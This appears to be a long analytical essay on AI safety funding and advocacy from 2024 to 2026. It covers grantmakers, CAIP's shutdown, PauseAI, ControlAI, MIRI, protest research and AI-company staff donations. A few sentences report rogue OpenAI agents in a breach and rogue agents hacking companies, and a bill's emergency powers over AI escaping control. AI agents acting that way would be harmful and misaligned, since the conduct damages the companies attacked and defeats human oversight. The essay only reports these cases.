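Research and training also continued. The same list includes $636,000 over two years for the Tony Blair Institute to publish papers on AI governance, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings. Pivotal Research received about $866,000 for research fellowships, and the Algorithmic Research Group received just over $1 million to test how far AI agents could speed up AI research.

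In late 2024 Muehlhauser responded to what he saw as misconceptions about this record. He thought frontier AI companies needed substantial regulation, and wrote that organisations Open Philanthropy had directed money to regularly advocated policies that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. But most of the money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, because Open Philanthropy was still unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. He added that when Open Philanthropy declined to fund work, it was often only because another funder was better placed to help. For instance, Good Ventures had reservations about some right-of-centre policy work, so Open Philanthropy recommended that work to other donors.

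Coefficient Giving's more recent calls for proposals suggest that it still funds research but has broadened its approach. *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* summarises its AI governance call, which closed on 25 January 2026 and covered research, training and general support for organisations. Grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year. In a notice reproduced in Granted AI's *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient expected its giving on AI governance to keep growing that year, but said its staff would spend more of their time finding important gaps themselves. By September it was advertising *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

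Research grants can also help the public hold developers to account. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, had investigated rogue OpenAI agents after a breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regulators and legislators will need people who can do that kind of work, whichever rules they adopt.

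### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is the clearest case of a group that put campaigning first and ran out of money. CAIP, a 501(c)(4), openly asked Congress for strict, mandatory rules on the most advanced AI. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including lobbyists who had worked on Capitol Hill for at least a decade.

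Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, would have required private audits of frontier models and created a small government office that could block a model's release if unsatisfied with the audit. Developers would have shared liability for catastrophic harm with the companies that built on their models. The bill would also have given the government emergency powers over AI systems that were escaping human control. Green-Lowe did not ask for a pause, because staffers responded to the idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but responded to proposals for mandatory audits with invitations to return.

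In less than two years CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff. In Green-Lowe's appeal for funds, published in May 2025, the director listed some results:

- Three congressional offices accepted edits that strengthened their draft AI bills.
- Three offices quoted the group's endorsement of their bills in press releases.
- Several offices invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and CAIP submitted 15.

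None of the three edited bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. That is plausible, but there is little evidence of whether the meetings would eventually have changed the law. Green-Lowe estimated that the movement had spent about $2 million on the group, or roughly $5,000 per meeting, ignoring the group's other work. The 406 meetings would have been good value at that price if even one had improved a major law, but expensive otherwise.

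In 2024, several donors wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe found hiring much harder than fundraising. In 2025, its funding fell by more than half. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left in May. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had turned it down, and it stopped operating soon afterwards.

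The former employee, who had been a research fellow at CAIP, first blamed funders' general dislike of advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world. CAIP had hired too fast and put some people in the wrong jobs. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Other advocacy groups had started without obvious money trouble, which also suggests that CAIP was partly at fault.

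Most of the 406 meetings took place in CAIP's second year, so the group lost its funding just as its activity was increasing. Funders may have learned something discouraging about the group, or they may have become more wary of politics. Open Philanthropy's rejection email supports both explanations. In it, Open Philanthropy doubted CAIP's political skill and judged its lobbying record too weak, though better than expected. It also acknowledged an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because they were politically sensitive and their tax treatment made donors scarce. A research organisation with the same management problems might therefore have survived.

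Green-Lowe objected that nobody could tell which it was, because the funders published no standard for a successful advocacy group. Before going into AI policy, Green-Lowe had helped run competitions for public homelessness grants, in which judges scored each application against written criteria and published the results. Open Philanthropy did publish general criteria, such as track record and strategic judgement, but its email contained no scores. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 but had no common standard for what earned a high score.

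One grantmaker replied that if funders rewarded meetings, groups would fill their calendars with pointless ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well, and letting funders override the total score if they explained why. CAIP would then have known what it had to improve while it still had money, though some guesswork would have remained.

Green-Lowe had also judged that campaigners should focus on Congress, since it could overrule the states. So far, the states have passed the main US laws on frontier AI. Congress could still override those laws, but by the end of 2026 donors would have seen more results from state campaigns than from federal ones.

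### How much money went to advocacy

The former research fellow also estimated what share of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Public grant lists suggested less than 2%, but they leave out gifts from individuals and some political grants, so the fellow raised the figure and used "less than 3%" as a headline. The underlying estimate was much less precise: a 90% confidence range of 1% to 15%. Someone familiar with the field gave a best guess of 2.5%.

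A 2.5% share of a guessed total of $800 million a year is $20 million. But the fellow thought the total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so the extremes run from $4 million to $300 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has a similar gap, since it relies on Coefficient's published grants and has no total for the unpublished ones. The estimate supports the claim that advocacy received a small minority of the money, but not a precise figure like 3%.

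These figures also predate the 2026 elections. By October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) was describing AI safety PACs as a major funding force, and *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on the same surge. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action alone equals the fellow's central estimate for a year of direct advocacy. But campaign spending does not pay for people to draft bills and brief staffers, so lobbying may still be short of money.

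Green-Lowe counted people instead of dollars and estimated that US AI governance had three full-time researchers for every advocate. The fellow considered 5:1 more realistic, or 13:1 with technical safety researchers included. The ratio depends heavily on how one classifies think tanks such as CSET and RAND, whose staff do research but also talk to policymakers. In a field of 75 researchers and 25 advocates, reclassifying 15 researchers as advocates would cut the ratio from 3:1 to 1.5:1.

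To explain the imbalance, Green-Lowe looked at the backgrounds of staff at five large AI safety funders. Only one person clearly had several years' experience of political advocacy. Green-Lowe counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 15% each, for a total of five. A similar count gave 19 researchers, or almost four for every advocate. The weights are arbitrary, but even generous weights for advocacy experience leave researchers in the majority. This majority could bias funders towards work they understand. It could also mean that people who considered research more valuable chose both to do it and to fund it.

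### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe thought the field already had more good ideas than it could use, and in a series of posts in 2025 listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into a usable text and promoted. GovAI had suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with the public, but had not written a clause for companies to add to their charters. Lawyers had proposed in 2021 that the government assure developers they could discuss safety standards without breaking competition law, but nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign. Scholars had made the case for strict liability, but advocates had not prepared bills for all fifty states.

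Another proposal would require frontier developers to carry insurance. CAIP's co-founder supported it, but the group never worked out how much cover to require, which harms to include or what would happen if a huge claim bankrupted the insurer. Proposals to monitor advanced chips lacked estimates of what the hardware would cost and how soon manufacturers could supply it. More lobbying can't settle these questions, so several of Green-Lowe's examples support a different kind of research, aimed at producing a workable bill, as much as they support advocacy.

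Muehlhauser's 2023 list supports the same conclusion, since none of its twelve ideas was ready to enact either. Charities can do much of this work as nonpartisan research, but researchers may not discover the practical obstacles unless they talk to officials. For example, CAIP had to decide where in government to put its proposed regulator. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards, told CAIP that the agency did not want to enforce AI safety rules, so CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

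Green-Lowe's strongest example of the harm done by waiting was the spring of 2023, when warnings from leading AI figures alarmed Congress. Green-Lowe thought safety advocates wasted this opportunity because they had neither a concrete bill nor a political network to support one. Muehlhauser had also wanted people in place before the crucial decisions, but mainly through careers in government, think tanks and AI companies. Open Philanthropy created a technology policy fellowship to help people start such careers. A congressional staffer who understands AI can recognise a good bill and help improve it, but someone outside Congress usually has to persuade other offices to support it, and a charity can do only a limited amount of that work.

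## The argument for mass mobilisation and a pause

Some campaigners think most legislators won't act on the dangers of AI, however well they are briefed, unless voters give them a reason to. These campaigners therefore doubt that research and lobbying are enough, and believe only public pressure can beat the developers' lobbyists. Many of them also want governments to go much further than a transparency law, by pausing the development of the most advanced AI or banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

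Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes make the fullest case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, published in mid-2026. Fournes runs PauseAI, an international protest and campaign group. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and no constituent has ever written to her about the subject. Six months of letters from voters would change her position even if the briefing stayed the same. A real member, Saskia Bricmont, told PauseAI in Brussels that she agreed with its stance but wanted to see more public support. This is weak evidence, because asking for public support can also be a polite way to say no. But the argument fits Stigler's exception, that majorities tend to win when they feel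 strongly.

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs five things: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan for enforcement, and people ready to exploit a sudden crisis. PauseAI works on public support, political will and readiness, and leaves the rest to experts and policy groups. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 3%. It should be higher in practice because the conditions are probably linked. For example, a frightened public would also move elites.

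### The groups and their money

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat server and is now a registered Dutch charity. It demands a binding international treaty to stop the training of the most capable AI systems. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries and had run on less than $600,000 in three years. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists its donations as €715,000 up to December 2025. The difference between the two figures may be money PauseAI had not yet spent. The Future of Life Institute is one of its funders, and PauseAI advertised four paid jobs when it announced the institute's grant. In their appeal, da Rui and Fournes expected the money to run out in October 2026. They said PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned.

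In February 2026 PauseAI helped organise a march of about 300 people past AI companies' London offices, which it described as the largest AI safety protest so far. It also held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest restrictions on developing models beyond certain capabilities. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a more modest suggestion, that the Act's code of practice could cover models that companies use internally.

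PauseAI US is a separate 501(c)(3) charity with three employees and, according to Longterm Wiki, revenue of $288,319 in 2024. It organises protests and letters to Congress, and planned a lobbying conference in Washington, PauseCon US, for April 2026. Nine people had given it $6,375 of the $10,000 it was seeking for software to manage supporters' calls to Congress. In May 2025 it ran a letter-writing campaign against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Nobody can tell how much the letters mattered, because the majority was so large.

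ControlAI wants an international prohibition on superintelligence, and campaigns for it mainly by briefing legislators and buying advertisements. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026). Over 110 UK lawmakers, including about half of those it briefed, had signed its campaign statement. But the statement calls for the British government to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is much weaker than a ban. ControlAI also counted 21 public declarations by UK lawmakers about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, which are a better sign of support for a prohibition.

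In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026), ControlAI describes how it would use a larger budget to seek a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). With $50 million a year, it would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and spend $16 million on advertising, enough to buy about 1.8 billion views at a typical $9 per thousand. It also hopes to build an email list of 2 million supporters. About 2% respond to each appeal to contact their representatives, so each appeal would produce about 40,000 messages, or about 90 per House seat if supporters were spread evenly across the country.

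ControlAI says the 10% is mostly gut feeling, and guesses that $500 million a year would raise the chance to 30%. On those numbers, each percentage point costs $5 million for the first $50 million and $22.5 million for the next $450 million. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compared ControlAI's recruitment of British parliamentarians with eight other UK campaigns and judged that more funding would probably be highly cost-effective for anyone worried about extinction. But recruiting parliamentarians is much easier than getting a treaty. ControlAI's US arm is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors.

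The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley took the longest to reach this position. In its early years it expected any AI regulation from Congress to be "completely unworkable" and relied on researchers' good sense. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, objected in 2003 that only a strong public movement could force companies and governments to build AI for everyone's benefit. MIRI spent most of the next two decades on technical research, then announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communication first. It now wants governments to create an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down or ban frontier projects.

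MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. Michael Dickens, the donor who debated funding with Kim, reported in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that MIRI planned to promote the book further, talk to policymakers and expand the team working out how to implement a ban. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $1.3 million in gifts to MIRI.

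The Future of Life Institute works mostly through public letters. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Neither letter stopped development, but Dickens thought the 2023 letter got more attention than most people would have expected. Besides Buterin's gift, the institute's *Finances* page mentions early money from Elon Musk and more than 1,500 donations in all.

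### A broad coalition or a single issue

These groups disagree about how far to widen their appeal. In March 2026 a rally called Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* used the rally to argue that a movement focused on extinction will stay small. It cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thought AI safety could never match the industry's money unless it allied with people already angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety or data centres.

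Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction. Measures that attract supporters, such as a moratorium on data centres, aren't necessarily good policy. Leicht also thought the field's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. ControlAI is strict about staying focused on extinction, and counts staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. PauseAI takes a middle course with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe. This carries some risk that the movement will drift away from extinction. One volunteer in PauseAI's Australian group estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in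 extinction than in other grievances about AI.

Events in late 2026 gave each side some support. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched the nonprofit Irreplaceable in August, and on 20 October it led walkouts across 50 US cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. The coalition was broad. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Women's March among the partners. In San Francisco, however, only about two dozen people came, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), and one of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

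In Britain the narrower message did better once the news changed. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September, after stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Only two people had attended the group's first protest in 2023. In November hundreds marched from the BBC to Downing Street (Anadolu Agency, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*). Fear of extinction can evidently recruit people, which counts against Transformer's view. But far more people signed up than marched, and a politician counting committed voters will care about the marchers.

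Some politicians had begun to respond. PauseAI's French chapter collected AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections. In the US, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman asking how many more AI scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Her demand for regulation was compatible with anything from a transparency law to the prohibition that MIRI and ControlAI want.

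### Violence and the radical flank

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people on social media cheered the attacker. Transformer concluded that angry people need an organised, peaceful outlet, and noted that decades of climate activism had not led to the violence one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. PauseAI's leaders list being associated with violence as one way their movement could fail, and say it would be catastrophic unless they acted fast.

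Moderate groups have a stake in this too, because radicals can make moderates in the same movement look reasonable by comparison, or they can discredit the whole movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines described an early example in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), finding that outside donors gave more to moderate US civil rights organisations as Black radicalism grew in the 1960s.

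Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, published as *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group alongside another group in the same movement, whose tactics and agenda the researchers varied separately. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when only its agenda was radical.

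A study of real protests found a small change in the same direction. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no control group, and a UN climate summit opened in the same week, so the protests may not explain the whole rise.

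PauseAI combines a radical demand with mild tactics. If the experimental results also hold for AI, that combination will do little to make advocates of audits or liability look moderate, and PauseAI rejects the tactics that might help them. Dickens reviewed the wider research and became fairly confident that large peaceful protests help their cause, but found mixed evidence on disruptive protests and no good evidence on small ones, and the AI protests of 2026 were mostly small.

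Harsh language caused a split even without violence. By early September 2026, PauseAI had withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, objecting to attacks on people's character. PauseAI US's founder, Holly Elmore, had publicly condemned individuals who worked for AI companies or were friendly with people who did. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one of Elmore's defenders felt her bluntness gave others permission to speak more freely. Another reader asked for evidence and doubted that similar moral condemnation had worked for animal rights.

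### Why large funders held back

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, raised the best-known doubts about a pause from inside a large funder. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that a worldwide pause would be the right choice if one person could decide it, but he was less sure about a partial one. A pause that covered only some developers could let less careful ones catch up, and progress might jump when it ended. This is one example of the uncertainty over whether intervention would help or harm, which led Open Philanthropy to favour research. PauseAI answers that it wants a treaty binding every country and has never asked for a unilateral halt. That answers the objection as far as PauseAI's goal is concerned, but a campaign for a treaty could still end with a law in only one country.

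Some readers of ControlAI's appeal worried that politicians who learn how powerful AI could be may race to build it. One argued that warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. ControlAI's defenders replied that entrepreneurs act alone, whereas democratic governments spread decisions across many people and so tend to be more cautious. Neither side had much evidence about how governments behave once they take superintelligence seriously.

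Credibility with lawmakers was a more immediate concern. The Long-Term Future Fund had already worried about it, and it was why Green-Lowe never asked Congress for a pause. ControlAI's experience is more encouraging, but most of it comes from Britain, where legislators endorsed regulation in general terms.

Funders also cannot control a movement once it grows. Some sceptics argued that companies or politicians would take over the public anger and use it to entrench themselves, citing the Interstate Commerce Commission, the US railroad regulator. PauseAI has tried to guard against this with a charter for its national groups and a revocable licence to use its name. It had no such control over PauseAI US, an independent organisation, and several people in the September dispute thought PauseAI should be the one to change its name.

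The tax on foundation lobbying partly explains the reluctance to fund ControlAI. As Dickens had pointed out to Kim, it does not explain why charities such as PauseAI US were also short of money. An anonymous commenter on the September dispute claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined broadly enough to include jokes by fictional characters. If so, the fund had become stricter, because it had earlier supported PauseAI US and offered to match gifts to MIRI.

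Critics also suspect that ties to developers influence funders. Elmore has said that Open Philanthropy kept PauseAI US waiting because it wanted Anthropic to win the AI race. Elmore is inferring the motive, though, and Open Philanthropy's stated doubts about advocacy would also explain the refusal.

Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020, according to its grant records, but this was before the institute called for a pause. The institute later became a funder of the pause movement. Individuals also contributed, among them Dickens, who planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US in 2025.

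Dickens put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%. Dickens did not expect the campaign for a pause to succeed but thought every other plan was worse, because nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction, and a ban would not require that knowledge. PauseAI US was small, had no grantmaker funding it at the time and was the only group Dickens knew of running letter-writing campaigns on AI bills. Most of Dickens's charitable money was also in a donor-advised fund, an account that can give only to charities, so that money could not go to ControlAI.

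Dickens thought most of the expected value came from a small chance that the protests would suddenly grow, perhaps after an alarming incident. The surge in Britain ten months later looked a lot like that. It came to PauseAI UK, which cost about £100,000 a year to run. When Miller, its director, appealed for funds, the group had no money of its own beyond June 2026. A donor who had waited for the surge before giving might have found no organisation to receive the volunteers.

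### What a funder can do to a movement

Funders may want a say in the aims of the movements they support. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes such a case in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). In its early decades the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation in the US, focused mainly on protecting Black people from lynching and mob violence. It was short of money, and in the 1920s it turned to the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation. Francis argues that the fund used this dependence to move the NAACP towards education, a process she calls "movement capture". The fund could do this by offering money for other work, without opposing the campaign against lynching.

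The new priority eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so the NAACP succeeded despite the capture. The NAACP also had some influence over the Garland Fund, because James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP through the 1920s, sat on the fund's board. Francis objects that wealthy outsiders helped decide which injustice Black Americans would fight first.

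Pause groups are vulnerable in the same way. PauseAI had enough money for four more months when it published its appeal, and one commenter suspected that it banned attacks on people's character for fear of upsetting big funders. That is a guess, and PauseAI gave other reasons for the rule, including its commitment to nonviolence. Membership fees would make such groups more independent, but they still raise very little. The French chapter, which PauseAI calls its first self-sustaining one, has just over a hundred paying members. At €10 a month each, a hundred members would bring in €12,000 a year, well short of one full-time salary.

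## The argument that developers and their staff can pay

In 2026 the campaign for AI rules began to receive large sums from AI developers and their staff. Anthropic gave $40 million to one advocacy group, and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave several million dollars of their own to candidates and super PACs. These gifts challenge the case for independent donors, who could spend their money on something else if companies and their staff will pay for the campaign. The argument is that a developer that takes costly precautions wants a law that makes its rivals take them too, and that employees who fear what they are building want somebody to restrain it.

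The theory allows for a company like this, but donations from its staff are harder to explain. An engineer who gives $7,000 to a candidate barely changes the odds that any law will pass, and may own shares that a strict law would make less valuable. Staff who give anyway are probably acting on conviction, so their donations are better evidence than the company's that insiders will spend money to support rules that would make them poorer.

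### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with several affiliated super PACs. They created it to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose main funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future says it supports federal AI rules and opposes only those that would stifle innovation.

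Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February 2026. "We don’t want to sit on the sidelines while these policies are developed," Anthropic (2026) wrote. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It also complained that few groups were mobilising people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". Donors outside the companies had made a similar argument about neglect for years.

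The company listed four priorities that it shared with the group:

- transparency about how frontier developers manage risks
- a federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules on the nearest serious dangers, namely AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic denied that the list was self-serving, writing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It wanted transparency rules to cover only the developers of the most powerful models, which counts against a suspicion Stigler's work would encourage, that Anthropic hoped to burden start-ups. But chip controls would handicap its Chinese competitors, so at least one item on the list could help Anthropic commercially.

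Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million on 21 July. It said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any candidate. The February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg Government reported on it that day under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

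Even with the restriction, Anthropic's money can increase a group's election spending. Suppose a group has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million of it on policy. If Anthropic's money covers the policy work, the group can move that $20 million to elections. Spending more on policy also lets a 501(c)(4) safely spend more on candidates under the tax limit on its election work.

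Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, at most a quarter of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic's July gift took the total above $100 million and the company's share to just under 40%, or less if other donors also gave that month. These are large sums for this field. Anthropic's $40 million would have covered the Center for AI Policy's minimum budget for 25 years. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported that the group also launched a $15 million project in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards.

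Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a further $1 million of his own in May to the group's super PAC, also called Public First. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted that the money could be used to support or oppose candidates. In April the company had also set up AnthroPAC, which employees fund voluntarily and which plans to give to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). By late May AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 but had not yet chosen any candidates. As few as 24 people giving the $5,000 maximum could have supplied that sum.

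So far only one company has this record. OpenAI has no employee-funded committee, and stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. Meta was funding super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

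### What the staff gave

Employees started by giving hard money to candidates. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI staff had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's analysis of federal filings in *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic's donors gave over $12,500 each on average, which implies about 70 people. The three largest donors gave $285,000 between them, almost a third of the total. The median donor gave $6,500, and the median gift was the legal maximum of $3,500.

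Much of the money went to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two state legislators running for Congress. Bores was the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener led the efforts to pass California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, added up what staff had given directly to each of them by the end of June. The averages are calculated from its totals.

| Employer and candidate | Donors | Total | Average per donor |
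|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff to Bores | 45 | $254,000 | $5,600 |
| Anthropic staff to Wiener | 34 | $200,000 | $5,900 |
| OpenAI staff to Bores | 16 | $86,000 | $5,400 |
| OpenAI staff to Wiener | 17 | $93,000 | $5,500 |

Most of these donors must have given close to the $7,000 limit. The case for giving this way is that a campaign can use the money for whatever it needs, including staff and rallies, and keeps control of its message. A super PAC has its own employees to pay, and its advertisements may embarrass the candidate. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety group, told Transformer that candidates want their campaigns fully funded with hard money first, and only then want help from outside groups. (Transformer's own main donor is Coefficient Giving, some of whose employees gave to the same candidates.)

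But hard-money donations are capped for each donor, and the richest researchers soon turned to super PACs. Five Anthropic employees, including the alignment researcher Jan Leike, gave $2.2 million to Public First. A sixth, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that backed Bores. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and another $200,000 to a new super PAC called Guardrails Alliance. Those seven people gave about $3.4 million, more than five times as much as all the donors in the table combined. Staff money is therefore more concentrated among a few people than the number of donors suggests.

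Cerón Uribe's reasons fit the view that insiders will pay out of fear. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports him saying that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Mission Local that he gave to Wiener partly because no US law required developers to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. Kate Woolverton, a DeepMind engineer, gave $250,000 to Public First. Business rivalry doesn't explain why people at OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the same side as Anthropic's employees. It may partly explain why Anthropic's employees gave, since rules could slow their rivals. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition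 between OpenAI and Anthropic".

### Guardrails Alliance

Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents. It started with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). The super PAC's federal filing showed receipts of only $741,778 by 30 June, so most of the $5 million may have been pledges or gone to its sister 501(c)(4). Curi reported that the two groups had together raised $11.7 million by mid-October.

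Press reports called the group one of tech workers, but the publicly known gifts only partly support that description. Seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000 by July, which is under 2% of the October total. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) listed two unions among the group's supporters, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. The 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors, so the workers' true share could be much higher.

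The group's method differs from Public First's. It attacks candidates who have had help from Leading the Future, and in October it announced $1.2 million of advertising against two Republicans and a Democrat (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). It aims to make the AI industry's support a liability. Some Democrats objected that this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI. A candidate's donors are also an imperfect guide to their views. Hashim and Irwin noted that Leading the Future spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

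Guardrails was part of a larger effort by AI safety groups and individuals, who had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October, according to Curi's figures. Some of that came from people who don't work for a developer, such as Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community. He started giving after seeing how the industry-backed Leading the Future raised and spent money, and worried that candidates would be too frightened of it to speak up about AI.

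### Brockman's second $25 million

Staff pressure may have had its largest effect by stopping a $25 million gift to the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC had said that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They gave the first half but not the second. OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, though Brockman called it a personal gift. At a meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who had helped to found the super PAC. OpenAI told Transformer, for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that Lehane had been consulted at the start and was no longer involved.

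*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post for employees on 1 June. The post said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI, and that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". The message stayed private until the *New York Times* obtained it in September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

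Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company, and Brockman's message largely supports that. But staff may have settled a decision that Brockman was already putting off. Leading the Future had expected the money by the end of March, so the gift was already overdue when employees confronted Lehane in May. Brockman had also said that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

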